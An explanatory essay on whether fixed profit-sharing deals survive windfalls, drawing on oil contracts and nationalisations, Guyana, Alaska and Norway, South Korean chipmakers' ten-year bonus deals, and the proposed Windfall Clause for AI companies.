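For about a century, governments and oil companies have signed contracts to share future gains, and huge discoveries and price jumps have often made those gains far larger than either side expected. Usually a foreign company pays for the exploration and drilling, and gives a share of the gains to the host state, which owns the oil. But the state also writes the law and controls the land where the wells are, so it can raise its own share.

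### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon argued that the terms of such contracts tend to go out of date as the state's bargaining position improves, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before anyone has found oil, the company can drill elsewhere, so the state has to offer generous terms. A few years later, the company has spent billions on wells and pipelines that it can't take away. Terms that seemed fair when it might have found nothing now look too generous. The state may also have learned enough to run the field itself, so it asks for more.

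This is time inconsistency again, with one difference. The company can plan for it when it writes the contract.

### How a contract can hold without a court

Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, work out what that contract would look like. In their model, a company invests every year, and the state can seize everything that year's investment produces. If it does, the company never invests again. The state therefore keeps the contract only if

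W ≥ R,

where R is this year's output and W is the present value of all the payments the state expects, including this year's.

In a made-up example, a company can run either a small project that costs 40 a year and produces 80, or a large one that costs 100 and produces 150. Money next year is worth 80 percent as much as money this year. The large project earns more profit (50 instead of 40) but gives the state more to seize. To keep the state from seizing the large project, the company would have to pay it 30 a year from the start, leaving 20 for itself. The small project requires payments of only 16 a year and leaves the company 24, so a company that had to offer the same terms every year would choose the small one.

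It can do better by paying late.

| | Same terms every year | Delayed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | Small project: state gets 16, company 24 | Small project: state gets 0, company 40 |
| Year 4 onwards | Small project: state gets 16, company 24 | Large project: state gets 31, company 19 |
| Value to the state at signing | 80 | 80 |
| Value to the company at signing | 120 | 146 |

At signing, the delayed payments are worth 80 to the state, just enough to protect the small project. Their value rises as they get closer, to 100 in the second year, 125 in the third and 156 in the fourth, when it is first enough to protect the large project. The company earns more without any loss to the state.

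In their 1990 working paper, Thomas and Worrall conclude that, in general, investment starts too low and grows, while the company's expected future returns decline. This pattern looks just like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but both sides agreed to it in advance. Someone who saw only the fourth year might think the state had squeezed the company, when the state was keeping to the original deal.

Now suppose the oil price doubles, so that the large project produces output worth 300 at the same cost and its profit rises from 50 to 200. If the contract pays the state a fixed 31 a year, keeping it is worth 156 to the state and seizing the output is worth 300, so the state seizes the output. If the contract instead pays the same 62.5 percent of profit as before, the state gets 125 this year. Keeping the contract is then worth only 250 if the price falls back next year, so the state still seizes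 the output. But if the price stays high, keeping the contract is worth 625, so the state keeps it.

There is some evidence that companies do delay. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) summarises a study of 3,494 oil and gas sites that belonged to seven large Western companies and began producing between 1960 and 1999. In countries with few constraints on the government, sites took about two years longer to reach two thirds of their 35-year production. Investment and tax payments also came later. The average country with weak institutions lost around $120 million a year this way.

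Geology, location and contract type did not explain the delay. The delay was absent in the early 1960s, when companies could still count on British, French or American forces to deter a seizure, and appeared after 1968, when the threat of intervention had faded. This timing fits the model well, although other things changed in those countries around the same time.

### When do governments take the oil?

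In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied government takeovers of oil companies around the world from 1960 to 2006. In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the paper, they counted 73 takeovers between 1960 and 2002, mostly in the 1970s, when oil prices were at record highs. Takeovers almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then resumed when prices rose again in the 2000s.

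Across countries and years, a takeover was more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend, and also when political institutions put fewer limits on the government. Both results held within individual countries over time, so permanent differences between countries, such as geology, can't explain them.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013) later reanalysed the same takeovers in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, adding some recent ones and leaving out countries that produced no oil. When the oil price rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), the chance of a takeover in a given year rose by 0.84 percentage points. The effect of institutions depended on the measure used. Legal limits on the executive made no clear difference. The chance was 0.7 percentage points lower with a better score on an index of investment risk, but that index includes a rating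 of expropriation risk, so this result is partly circular.

*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) followed 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counted a nationalisation when a state set up a majority state-owned oil company. An oil price three standard deviations above average raised the yearly chance of nationalisation from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy cut it from 3 percent to under 1 percent, though Mahdavi considers the evidence on institutions weaker than that on prices.

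A 1 percent yearly chance of takeover adds up to about 10 percent over a decade, and a 4 percent yearly chance adds up to about a third. So high prices made takeovers several times more likely, but a typical contract would probably have escaped one even in a decade-long boom. Takeovers were also limited across all industries. Thomas and Worrall report in a working paper that at least 1,535 foreign firms in 76 developing countries lost their property between 1960 and 1976, but these firms held only 4.4 percent of the value of foreign-owned firms in those countries.

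Tomz and Wright (2008) argue that governments may seize property opportunistically, which is most tempting in booms, or out of desperation, and that the balance depends on how much leaders dislike risk. Resentment can also matter. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, when prices were low, which the price theory doesn't predict. Mahdavi points out that Britain had been taking more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran was, while Saudi Arabia and the United States split the profit from Saudi oil almost equally, and Saudi Arabia didn't nationalise until 1974. This compares only two countries, but it suggests that terms that look unfair are more fragile.

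Takeovers are only the most visible breaches, and governments also break terms in other ways. In 2006, for example, Russia forced Shell to cut its stake in the Sakhalin field from 55 to 27.5 percent at a price widely considered far below market value. Several other governments imposed surprise windfall taxes as prices rose between 2003 and 2008.

Stroebel and van Benthem think the terms of oil contracts are partly why states broke them. In a sample of 2,468 contracts from 38 countries, they found that in almost every country the state received the same share of each extra dollar whether oil cost $60 or $100 a barrel. Angola was the only clear exception. In their model, such terms leave the company with so much money at very high prices that some states will break the contract. Both sides may avoid asking for better terms partly because raising the subject suggests that someone is already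 planning a breach.

### Guyana kept a contract that many Guyanese resent

Guyana signed its contract with a group led by ExxonMobil in June 2016. Days later, Exxon estimated that the first field held between 0.8 and 1.4 billion barrels. The full contract area, the Stabroek block, holds at least 11 billion, according to Offshore Engineer's *ExxonMobil Offshore Oil Venture in Guyana Recoups Initial Costs* (2026). The block produces more than 900,000 barrels a day in a country of about a million people. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, making it one of the few real cases of explosive growth under a fixed agreement.

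Under Guyana's 2016 contract, the companies could take up to 75 percent of the oil to cover their costs, and they split the rest evenly with the government. That gave Guyana 12.5 percent in the early years, plus a 2 percent royalty. Many Guyanese considered this far too little once they learned how much oil there was. In 2023 the government published tougher terms for new blocks but did not change the 2016 contract. The new terms included a 10 percent royalty, a 10 percent tax on profits and a 65 percent limit on the share of oil used to cover costs. Even before the profits tax, they would give Guyana at least 27.5 percent.

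By July 2026 the companies had recovered the $55 billion they had invested, about two years earlier than expected, because they had developed the block quickly. In August, President Irfaan Ali announced that Guyana was now entitled to 39.8 percent of production, as Offshore Engineer's *Guyana Now Entitled to Nearly 40% of Production from Stabroek* (2026) reported. Only about a fifth of the oil now goes toward costs. Guyana's share more than tripled with no change to the contract, and fast growth made the increase happen sooner. Exxon is also doing well, and expects its free cash flow from Guyana to double between 2025 and 2030.

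The argument has since moved to what counts as a cost. The contract has no ring-fencing clause to stop the companies from charging a new project's costs against oil from older ones. Civil-society critics say this omission costs the country billions (Martinez, 2026, *Guyana Ring-Fencing Gap*). On 12 November, the government approved Longtail, a $12.5 billion gas project due to start in 2030 (Santos, 2026, *Guyana Approves Exxon's US$12.5B Gas Project*). The ministry responsible denied that the new costs would push Guyana's share back to 12.5 percent (Santos, 2026, *Guyana Denies Oil Share Fell Back to 12.5%*). In a statement carried by The Rio Times on 1 December, Guyana also said it had never discussed ring-fencing the project with Exxon (*Guyana Denies Exxon Advised on Cost Limit*, 2026).

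A rough calculation supports the ministry on the narrow point. At $85 a barrel, the block earns about $28 billion a year. If the companies charged Longtail's cost evenly over four years and other costs stayed the same, Guyana's share would fall from 39.8 to about 34 percent. Even if they charged it all in one year, the share would be about 17 percent. But a drop of nearly six points would cost Guyana about $1.6 billion a year while it lasts, and further projects could prolong it. Guyana gets some of that money back later if the projects succeed.

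The contract has stood partly because it bars Guyana from changing the terms without the companies' consent, and they could take a dispute to international arbitration. Ali's government has argued that breaking the contract would scare off investors, and it has had a lot of investment to lose because the companies have kept starting new projects. Venezuela also claims about two thirds of Guyana's territory, including waters that cover part of the block, so Guyana has good reason to keep two large American companies, Exxon and Chevron, on its side. A government with no hostile neighbour and no new projects coming might have acted differently. The rising share must have helped too, because it gave a patient government a reason to wait.

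### Alaska stopped following its formula

In Guyana the recipient might have demanded more. In Alaska the payer decided to pay less.

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties would go into a permanent fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. Under a separate law, the state paid residents a yearly dividend. To calculate it, the state added up the fund's net income over the past five years, took 21 percent of the total, and divided half of that among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $3 billion every year, for example, residents would share about $1.6 billion a year.

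The state followed this formula from the early 1980s until 2015, when each resident received $2,072. The dividend had many defenders, which should keep a programme safe. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using any of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget.

The oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska, which had no income tax or state sales tax, was suddenly short billions of dollars. The dividend formula didn't adjust for the shortfall because it was based on the fund's investment earnings, which were still strong. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022.

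State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the government. The state constitution forbids setting aside revenue in advance for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment exempted royalties deposited in the fund, but the court held that it did not exempt dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula.

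An election did not restore the formula either. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 governor's race after promising full dividends and repayment of the amounts withheld, but the legislature refused to fund them. Alaskans received $1,000 each in 2025, when the formula, which is still law, would have paid well over $3,000.

Alaska made both promises at about the same time, to the same people and about the same oil. The constitutional promise to leave the fund's principal alone has held, but the state stopped following the dividend formula, which was set in an ordinary law, the first time it became really expensive. Protecting the principal was also easier because it didn't require anyone to find money in the yearly budget. The state abandoned the formula because its income fell, not because of a windfall. A similar problem could follow an AI boom if a government tied payments to one source of income,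 such as share prices, and paid them from another.

### Norway kept one rate through several booms

Norway introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after prices had jumped, and applied it to companies that were already producing, changing terms that had been settled. The government raised the rate in 1980 and cut it after prices collapsed in 1986. Since 1992, though, the special tax and the ordinary company tax have together taken 78 percent of profits, through price booms and crashes.

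The latest big test came in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove gas prices up sharply. Norway's petroleum revenue more than tripled from the year before, but the government did not change the petroleum tax rate. That same year it raised its tax on hydropower and proposed a new one on salmon farming, so it was willing to change the rules for profitable industries.

Britain shares the North Sea with Norway but has taxed its oil very differently. According to Thomas and Worrall's working paper, Britain changed its basic North Sea tax rate several times between 1978 and 1982, taking it from 45 to 75 percent. In 2022 it added a 25 percent windfall levy to the existing total rate of 40 percent, then raised the levy twice. By late 2024 the total was 78 percent, the same as Norway's, but companies that had invested under the old rate had not planned for it.

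The size of Norway's share probably explains part of the difference. In Stroebel and van Benthem's data, Norway received about 63 cents of each extra dollar on the price of a barrel, while Britain received 45. Norway's figure may be lower than its 78 percent tax rate because the data include gas, whose price doesn't follow the oil price exactly. When companies already hand over most of a windfall, voters have less to be angry about. Raising the rate from 78 to 88 percent would also do a lot of damage for a modest gain, because it would cut what companies keep by almost half.

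Norway also shares the losses. Since 2005, a company with no taxable profits has been able to claim back 78 percent of its exploration spending. If it spends 100 on a dry well, the state bears 78 of the loss, and if it makes a profit of 1,000, the state takes 780. This makes the tax much more like joint ownership than a levy on lucky companies. But Norway also has strong institutions and still wants companies to explore, so the tax's design can't fully explain why the terms have lasted. The terms have not been perfectly stable either, since the government gave companies temporary tax relief when prices crashed in 2020.

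### How far does oil resemble AI?

An oil field stays where it is for decades, so a company that wants the oil has to deal with the government there. A data centre is also hard to move once built, but it loses value quickly. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, the rate Albrecht used in his reply to Piketty's theory, three quarters of their value is gone after four years. A state that seized a data centre would soon own outdated equipment, and the company could build the next generation elsewhere. The obsolescing bargain should therefore be weaker for AI, unless a country has something else companies need, such as cheap power or a very large market.

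AI companies can also use defences that Thomas and Worrall's working paper describes in other industries. Firms have split production between countries, chosen technology that locals can't run without help, and held back part of an investment so that they still have more to offer. Imperial Oil, for instance, resumed a Canadian tar-sands project in six stages after a dispute over energy policy. An AI company does something similar, perhaps without intending to, when it hosts a model abroad but keeps the means of updating it at home. Some researchers doubted that the obsolescing bargain applied to manufacturing. In Mexico's car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign firms and lobbied for them.

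Oil booms also end, while AI's gains may keep growing. In the worked example, a lasting boom protected a company that paid a share of its profits because the state had more to lose, but that assumed the state could produce nothing after a seizure. Stroebel and van Benthem assume the state can run the field itself, only slightly less efficiently, and conclude that lasting high prices make seizure more tempting. In the example, a state that could run the large project with a tenth less output would earn 170 a year from it during a lasting boom. The contract pays the state only 125, so it would have no reason to keep the contract. Whether continued AI growth protects an agreement may then depend on whether a government could keep the seized computers running and supplied with new chips and software, which few governments could do today.

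Unlike most host states, the United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and much of the capacity they have built, so they can't easily escape its laws. Britain and Norway are better guides to what the US government might do than the countries that nationalised their oil in the 1970s, and Britain's record suggests repeated tax changes rather than seizure.

Outside Alaska, oil contracts offer less evidence about payers who want to reduce their payments. Stroebel and van Benthem observe that oil companies don't usually break their tax agreements, because a state could sue them in their home country. A company that has promised its workers part of an AI windfall is in a different position, because it makes the payments itself and may know far more about its profits than the workers do.

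## What happened to the ten-year bonus deals at South Korea's chipmakers?

SK hynix's bonus deal is the closest real test so far of whether a fixed profit share can survive an AI boom. The company and its unions agreed to pay a set percentage of profits as bonuses for ten years, and a year later profits were several times larger than anyone had forecast.

The 10 percent figure predates the ten-year deal. In 2021, after a dispute over bonuses, SK hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into a yearly pool for workers, according to Kim's *SK Hynix "Pay Performance Bonuses Using 10% of Operating Profit"*. Until then it had based bonuses on economic value added, a measure of profit that also subtracts the cost of the company's capital. Operating profit is easier for workers to check because the company publishes it, and SK hynix also promised to tell them every quarter what bonus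 to expect.

But no worker could receive more than 1,000 percent of monthly base salary, or about half a year's pay. In 2025 the union demanded an end to this ceiling. After 11 rounds of talks failed, it held the first all-out protest rally in the company's history, The Asia Business Daily reported. In a September agreement, SK hynix abolished the ceiling and kept the pool at 10 percent. It would pay 80 percent of each bonus at once and the rest over the next two years. The system would run for ten years, and the company hoped it would help attract and keep skilled staff.

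### How far the payments outgrew the forecast

At the time, forecasts put SK hynix's operating profit for 2025 at about 37 trillion won. The actual profit was 47.2 trillion, and the bonus pool came to roughly 4.5 trillion, according to Moon. An employee with a salary of 100 million won got a bonus of about 148 million, nearly three times what the old ceiling would have allowed.

The next surprise was much larger. By August 2026, the forecast for the year had reached 250 trillion won, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). A tenth of that is 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly $500,000) for each of some 35,000 employees. The company had made 98.2 trillion won in the first half, according to *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026), so the forecast assumed an even better second half.

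### How the company reopened the deal

Management began separate wage talks with three unions in June. It did not ask to lower the bonus percentage, but it proposed paying up to 70 percent of the bonuses in company shares. It had originally promised cash, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

Workers had reason to prefer cash, as SK hynix's share price fell from a high of 2.919 million won on 22 June to 1.5 million by 19 August, amid fears that the AI building boom was close to its peak. Shares worth 420 million won at the high would have been worth about 216 million by then. The unions also argued that changing a ten-year agreement after one year would damage trust, and on 13 August they threatened collective action. The same day, other employees founded a fourth union whose first principle was to oppose replacing any of the cash with shares. Within a week it had more than 3,300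 members, a little under a tenth of the workforce.

Management and the existing unions reached a compromise on 20 August, under which workers would get 40 percent of each bonus in cash and 60 percent in shares. Five days later, the production workers rejected it by 7,535 votes to 7,510. The company had offered to let them take up to 80 percent of the 2026 bonus in cash, as Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*. They could have had as much cash up front that year as under the original deal, so many who voted no were probably thinking of the later years, or of the principle.

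On 2 September, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told employees that the 10 percent would stay. The company needs shareholders' approval to buy the shares it would hand out, and he said it would pay in cash if they refused (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "성과급 10% 약속…주총 부결돼도 현금 지급"*). He also called the 2025 agreement a "broad framework" whose details the two sides were still working out (Jie, 2026, *SK hynix revises bonus deal with more cash, greater choice*). The workers who had voted no thought cash was part of the promise.

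A revised deal split the bonus evenly between cash and shares. On 16 September the production workers approved it by 8,731 votes to 6,566, or 57 percent. The fourth union took no part in the talks because it had only just gained legal recognition.

### What survived and what did not

The table compares the three versions. The terms for the last one come from *SK하이닉스 임단협 3주 만에 가결…PS 세금 보전·이연금 일시지급* (권, 2026).

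| | September 2025 deal | August 2026 deal (rejected) | September 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the pool | 10% of operating profit, no ceiling | Same | Same |
| Cash in the first year | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Shares in the first year | None | 40% | 30% |
| Paid over the next two years | 20%, in cash | 20%, in shares | 20%, in shares |

The bonus percentage is unchanged, there is still no ceiling, and the term still runs to 2034. Workers still receive 80 percent of the bonus in the first year and 20 percent later, but they get less of it in cash. On a bonus of 700 million won, the first-year cash payment falls from 560 million won to 350 million.

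They lost less money than that suggests. If the share price has fallen by the first day workers can sell, the company will make up the difference in cash and cover the tax on that cash. For example, if a worker receives shares worth 210 million won and the price falls by 30 percent before that day, the company pays another 63 million. Workers who sell that day get at least the promised amount, while those who keep the shares take the risk from then on. SK hynix also agreed to pay early, with interest, the 20 percent of the 2025 bonus it still owed, which was worth about 31 million won to someone on a salary of 100 million.

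So this was a renegotiation, and the recipients got something in return for their concessions. But the company started it after only one year, and 43 percent of those who voted still opposed it. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that the unions also agreed to let the company defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss.

It is not clear what SK hynix gained. Buying shares for workers costs about as much as paying them in cash, and the price guarantee could make shares more expensive. Shares may give workers a reason to care about the company's future, though workers can sell most of them immediately. Samsung had agreed to pay in shares a few weeks before SK hynix's talks began, which gave management a precedent to cite.

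### Samsung's version

Samsung Electronics reached its own deal on 20 May 2026, about half an hour before a planned strike, with the labour ministry mediating. On top of an existing bonus, workers in its chip division will share an uncapped special bonus pool equal to 10.5 percent of "business performance", a measure the company and union agreed on. The deal lasts ten years, with one set of conditions for 2026 to 2028 and another for 2029 to 2035, according to *성과급이냐 사실상 배당이냐...삼성·SK 보상안 소송전 간다* (전, 2026).

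Samsung pays the whole special bonus, after tax, in shares. Workers can sell a third of them immediately, another third after one year and the rest after two. They bear more risk than SK hynix's workers do, but Samsung never promised them cash, so it had no cash promise to withdraw. Splitting the ten years into two periods may also make the deal easier to keep, since the conditions change on a date both sides chose in advance. The measure of profit may be a weakness, because the two sides could later disagree over what counts as business performance, much as Guyana and its critics disagree over what counts as a cost.

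### The shareholders object

The bonuses come out of profits that might otherwise have gone to shareholders. In 2025, SK hynix's workers were due about 4.5 trillion won in bonuses, while its shareholders received 2.1 trillion won in dividends. The Republic of Korea Shareholder Activism Headquarters (a rough translation), which represents small investors, argues that paying workers a fixed share of profit amounts to a dividend and needs a shareholder vote.

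In July the group filed criminal complaints against the heads of both companies, alleging that they had breached their duty to shareholders (Lee, 2026, *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals*). It accused Samsung's managers of giving in to an unlawful union demand and SK hynix's chief executive of agreeing to the bonuses without facing a strike. It also accused the labour minister of abusing his power by intervening at Samsung. By early August the police had opened investigations into the executives (张, *韩国警方立案调查三星、SK海力士CEO，涉嫌“绩效奖金”方面的背信罪*). Individual shareholders have also sued Kwak.

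The companies and unions reply that the bonuses are pay, and that chipmakers have to compete for engineers. Shareholder groups also warn that a formula agreed in a boom could become a burden in a slump. They are partly right. New bonuses would shrink along with profit, but SK hynix would still owe employees for earlier good years. The main risk is in those obligations, which include the deferred shares and any compensation for a fall in their price.

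In June the government was considering a law that would require a shareholder vote on deals like these, but it had not decided whether the law would cover existing ones. Most of the models in earlier sections assume that a court either enforces an agreement or stays out of it, but in South Korea a court or a new law could undo an agreement that both parties want to keep.

SK hynix has since offered its shareholders four times the expected bonus pool. In late November, as chip shares fell, it reaffirmed a plan to return 100 trillion won to them in 2026, including at least 30 trillion in dividends (박, 2026, *반도체주 급락 속…SK하이닉스, '100조 주주환원' 재확인*). The company held 99 trillion won in net cash at the end of September, so it could easily have paid the workers in cash.

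### Everyone else asks for a share

A bonus of 700 million won equals about 26 years of full-time pay at the 2027 minimum wage of 10,700 won an hour. Unions in carmaking, shipbuilding and information technology soon demanded a fixed share of their own companies' profits. The head of the Minimum Wage Commission said that the cleaners and maintenance workers at the chipmakers' partner firms had contributed too (Jung, 2026, *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them*). A member of parliament wanted money for farmers and fishermen, arguing that they had made sacrifices in the trade deal with the United States.

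None of these groups had a contract that covered the windfall, so they had to argue that part of the profits was "excess", and nobody could say how much. At a government forum in July, one labour expert pointed out that Korea had not settled whether to measure the excess from operating profit or net profit. The labour ministry said that it had no criteria and only wanted to start a discussion. *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) reports that a rumour that the government had asked the two chipmakers to cancel their wage deals spread so widely on 1 July that both companies and the government had to deny it.

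The government already had a claim on the chipmakers' profits through taxes. By late September it expected to collect over 50 trillion won more in 2026 than it had projected earlier in the year. It plans to put much of the windfall into a Future Fund of at least 100 trillion won, which would invest in new industries, education, poorer regions and support for young people, as Jun (2026) reported in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*.

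The same plan would overhaul a much older fixed agreement, a law that gives local education authorities 20.79 percent of most national taxes. Under this formula, a boom in chip profits automatically increases school budgets. An extra 50 trillion won in tax revenue could add up to about 10 trillion won. The government also wants to overhaul a similar formula for local governments. SK hynix kept its bonus percentage during the boom and changed the form of payment, whereas the government is reopening the percentage that schools receive.

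Most households have seen little of the boom. On 30 November Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, suggested returning some of the extra tax revenue to citizens as a national dividend or "K-Bonus". He cited a Bank of Korea estimate that the boom had created 576 trillion won of extra value in 2026, with 328 trillion going to companies, 177 trillion to the government and 41 trillion to households (이, 2026, *'반도체 호황' 삼전닉스 덕에 '더 걷힌 세금'…찬반 논란 불 지핀 '국민 보너스'*). Households' real income in the third quarter was 2.1 percent lower than a year earlier.

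The K-Bonus payments under discussion are small. Some analysts think the government could redirect a fifth of the Future Fund's planned spending for 2027, which would give each person about 150,000 won, according to Kim (2026), in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes*. An average SK hynix worker's bonus would be more than 4,600 times as large. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says the government can redirect money only to existing programmes, so a K-Bonus would need a supplementary budget, which parliament would have to approve. The opposition calls the idea a bid for votes and warns that it would add to inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates. As of 6 December, the K-Bonus was still only a proposal.

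### Why the tenth has held so far

The repeated-game model fits the survival of the 10 percent best. A tenth of a year's profit is about 36 days' profit, whether the year's total is 37 trillion won or 250 trillion. A five-week strike that stopped all production would therefore cost SK hynix roughly what it could save by refusing to pay that year's bonus. Both sums grow with profits, so the boom did not make refusal more attractive. (A real strike might not stop a highly automated plant, and the company could fill some of the delayed orders later.) Workers also have more to lose from a strike as profits rise, since a tenth of the lost profit would have been theirs. That may be one reason a majority accepted the shares.

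The uncapped share gave workers a reason to defend the deal that included it. Under the 2021 deal, they stopped gaining from the boom once their bonuses reached the ceiling, so they had every reason to reopen the terms.

Models of limited commitment explain part of the rest. In these models, terms change only when one side would otherwise leave, and only by enough to keep that side in. This fits management's concessions after the August vote, when ten more percentage points of cash and better protection were enough to win over the workers. The models don't explain why management reopened the deal, since a company with 99 trillion won in net cash was very unlikely to abandon it. Pressure from people outside the contract may have mattered more, as it often does with taxes. Paying staff $500,000 each in cash is awkward when shareholders are suing and real incomes are falling, though nobody at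 SK hynix has given that as the reason.

All of this happened in one industry during one boom, in a country where workers can strike and sue. The chipmakers also still need their engineers. A company whose AI could replace its engineers would lose much less from a strike and have less reason to worry about staff leaving for a rival.

The deal has also paid out only once, on 2025 profits. The much larger bonus for 2026 is due in early 2027. If the fall in chip shares is a sign that profits have peaked, SK hynix will have to pay that bonus just as it expects less profitable years.

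## Can an AI company bind itself to share extreme profits?

SK hynix's workers can strike if the company stops paying them. An AI company that promises part of its profits to humanity faces no such threat, because the recipients don't work for it and may never have heard of the promise. The main things that could hold the company to its promise are the courts and the risk to its reputation.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that would bind an AI company to give away part of its profits in any year when they passed a set fraction of world output. The company would sign the contract with an organisation that distributes the money for the common good. OpenAI helped fund the work, which cites OpenAI's own cap on investors' profits as a precedent.

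### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

The proposal includes an illustrative set of brackets that work like income tax brackets.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $3.6 trillion in a year, or 3 percent of it. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.4 trillion, which is $480 billion. The total is about $491 billion, or 13.6 percent of its profit. Since the brackets rise with world output, a company whose profit only keeps pace with the economy never moves into a higher bracket.

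A company in the second bracket would pay very little. SK hynix, with a forecast operating profit of roughly $180 billion for 2026, would fall in that bracket and owe about $0.6 billion, compared with about $18 billion in bonuses for its own staff. O'Keefe and colleagues included these small payments partly because a company that had paid for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant the contract to be binding.

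A company might sign because it would benefit immediately and might never have to pay. Signing could help it recruit researchers who care about AI's effects on society. Governments might also be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share. In 1946, the company that had mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined, since he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

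O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 percent a year, they estimate that signing would cost the company about $650 million today, which is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the company then learned that it had an even chance of owing the same yearly sum starting in five years, the same method would put the cost at about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. Even a company that had been happy to sign would then have a very strong reason to look for a way out.

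Signing early also helps the contract withstand a lawsuit by shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can give money away only if they reasonably believe this benefits the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider the contract's expected cost on the day it was signed. In 2005, for example, Facebook was worth about $100 million and gave its head, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options that later brought him over $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

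A company already close to a windfall could not use this argument. It would have to persuade a court that giving away hundreds of billions of dollars was good for its shareholders. It may therefore become legally unable to sign at about the same time as it stops wanting to.

### Why rivals might want each other to sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives companies a different reason to sign, which is to make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous.

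In their model, each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Each company values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures how much the company minds losing. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

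Now suppose every company has pledged to donate a share τ of the prize. Let w measure how much a company minds the money going to good causes, so that a donated dollar is worth 1 − w as much to it as a dollar it keeps. Winning is then worth 1 − τw, and e shrinks to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw),

because winning no longer brings so much more than losing. If w is 0.3 and the companies pledge 68 percent of the prize, e falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the leader chooses complete safety. Winning is worth only 0.8 now, but the leader is sure to get it, whereas before it had a 40 percent chance of getting 1. The pledge doubles the leader's expected payoff, and the losers gain too.

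The contract takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one bound by it. Bova and colleagues then ask whether companies would want to leave once they learned who was ahead. They usually would not, because leaving would bring back the danger of a close race, but a leader with a comfortable margin might. For example, if the companies have pledged the whole prize, winning is worth 0.7. A leader would then want to keep the contract if its safety without the contract would be 0.4, but would rather leave if it would be 0.8.

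The result also depends on companies valuing what they give away. In the paper's standard example, companies that don't yet know who is ahead gain from pledging the whole prize only if a donated dollar is worth at least 60 cents to them. A founder who cares about the causes may value donations that highly, but a pension fund that owns shares in the company probably values them far less. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to the companies, the pledge doesn't make the race any safer.

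A bigger limitation is that the model ends when a company wins the race. By then, the winner has already benefited from a safer race, and paying would only cost it money. Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Their result is good evidence that companies could have reasons to stay in the agreement during the race, but it doesn't explain why the winner would pay afterwards.

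### What a court could do about a breach

A court can work out fairly easily what a company owes once it has earned windfall profits, but a breach before then is much harder to deal with. For example, a company might have an unreleased AI that will probably earn trillions of dollars, although hardly anyone outside the company knows this. It could sell the AI to a second company that has not signed the agreement, with its shareholders receiving shares in the buyer. The first company would then never make a windfall profit, so it would never owe anything under the brackets.

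*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on how the contract would work in different legal systems, argues that English courts would often have no adequate remedy. Damages should put the injured party where it would have been if the company had kept the contract, but judges disregard gains that were too remote and speculative. A judge who doubts that any company will ever earn 1 percent of world output might award almost nothing. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but it usually will not if money would be an adequate substitute or if the order would interfere with the rights of a good-faith buyer. A company that expects to pay little or nothing in damages may choose to break the contract.

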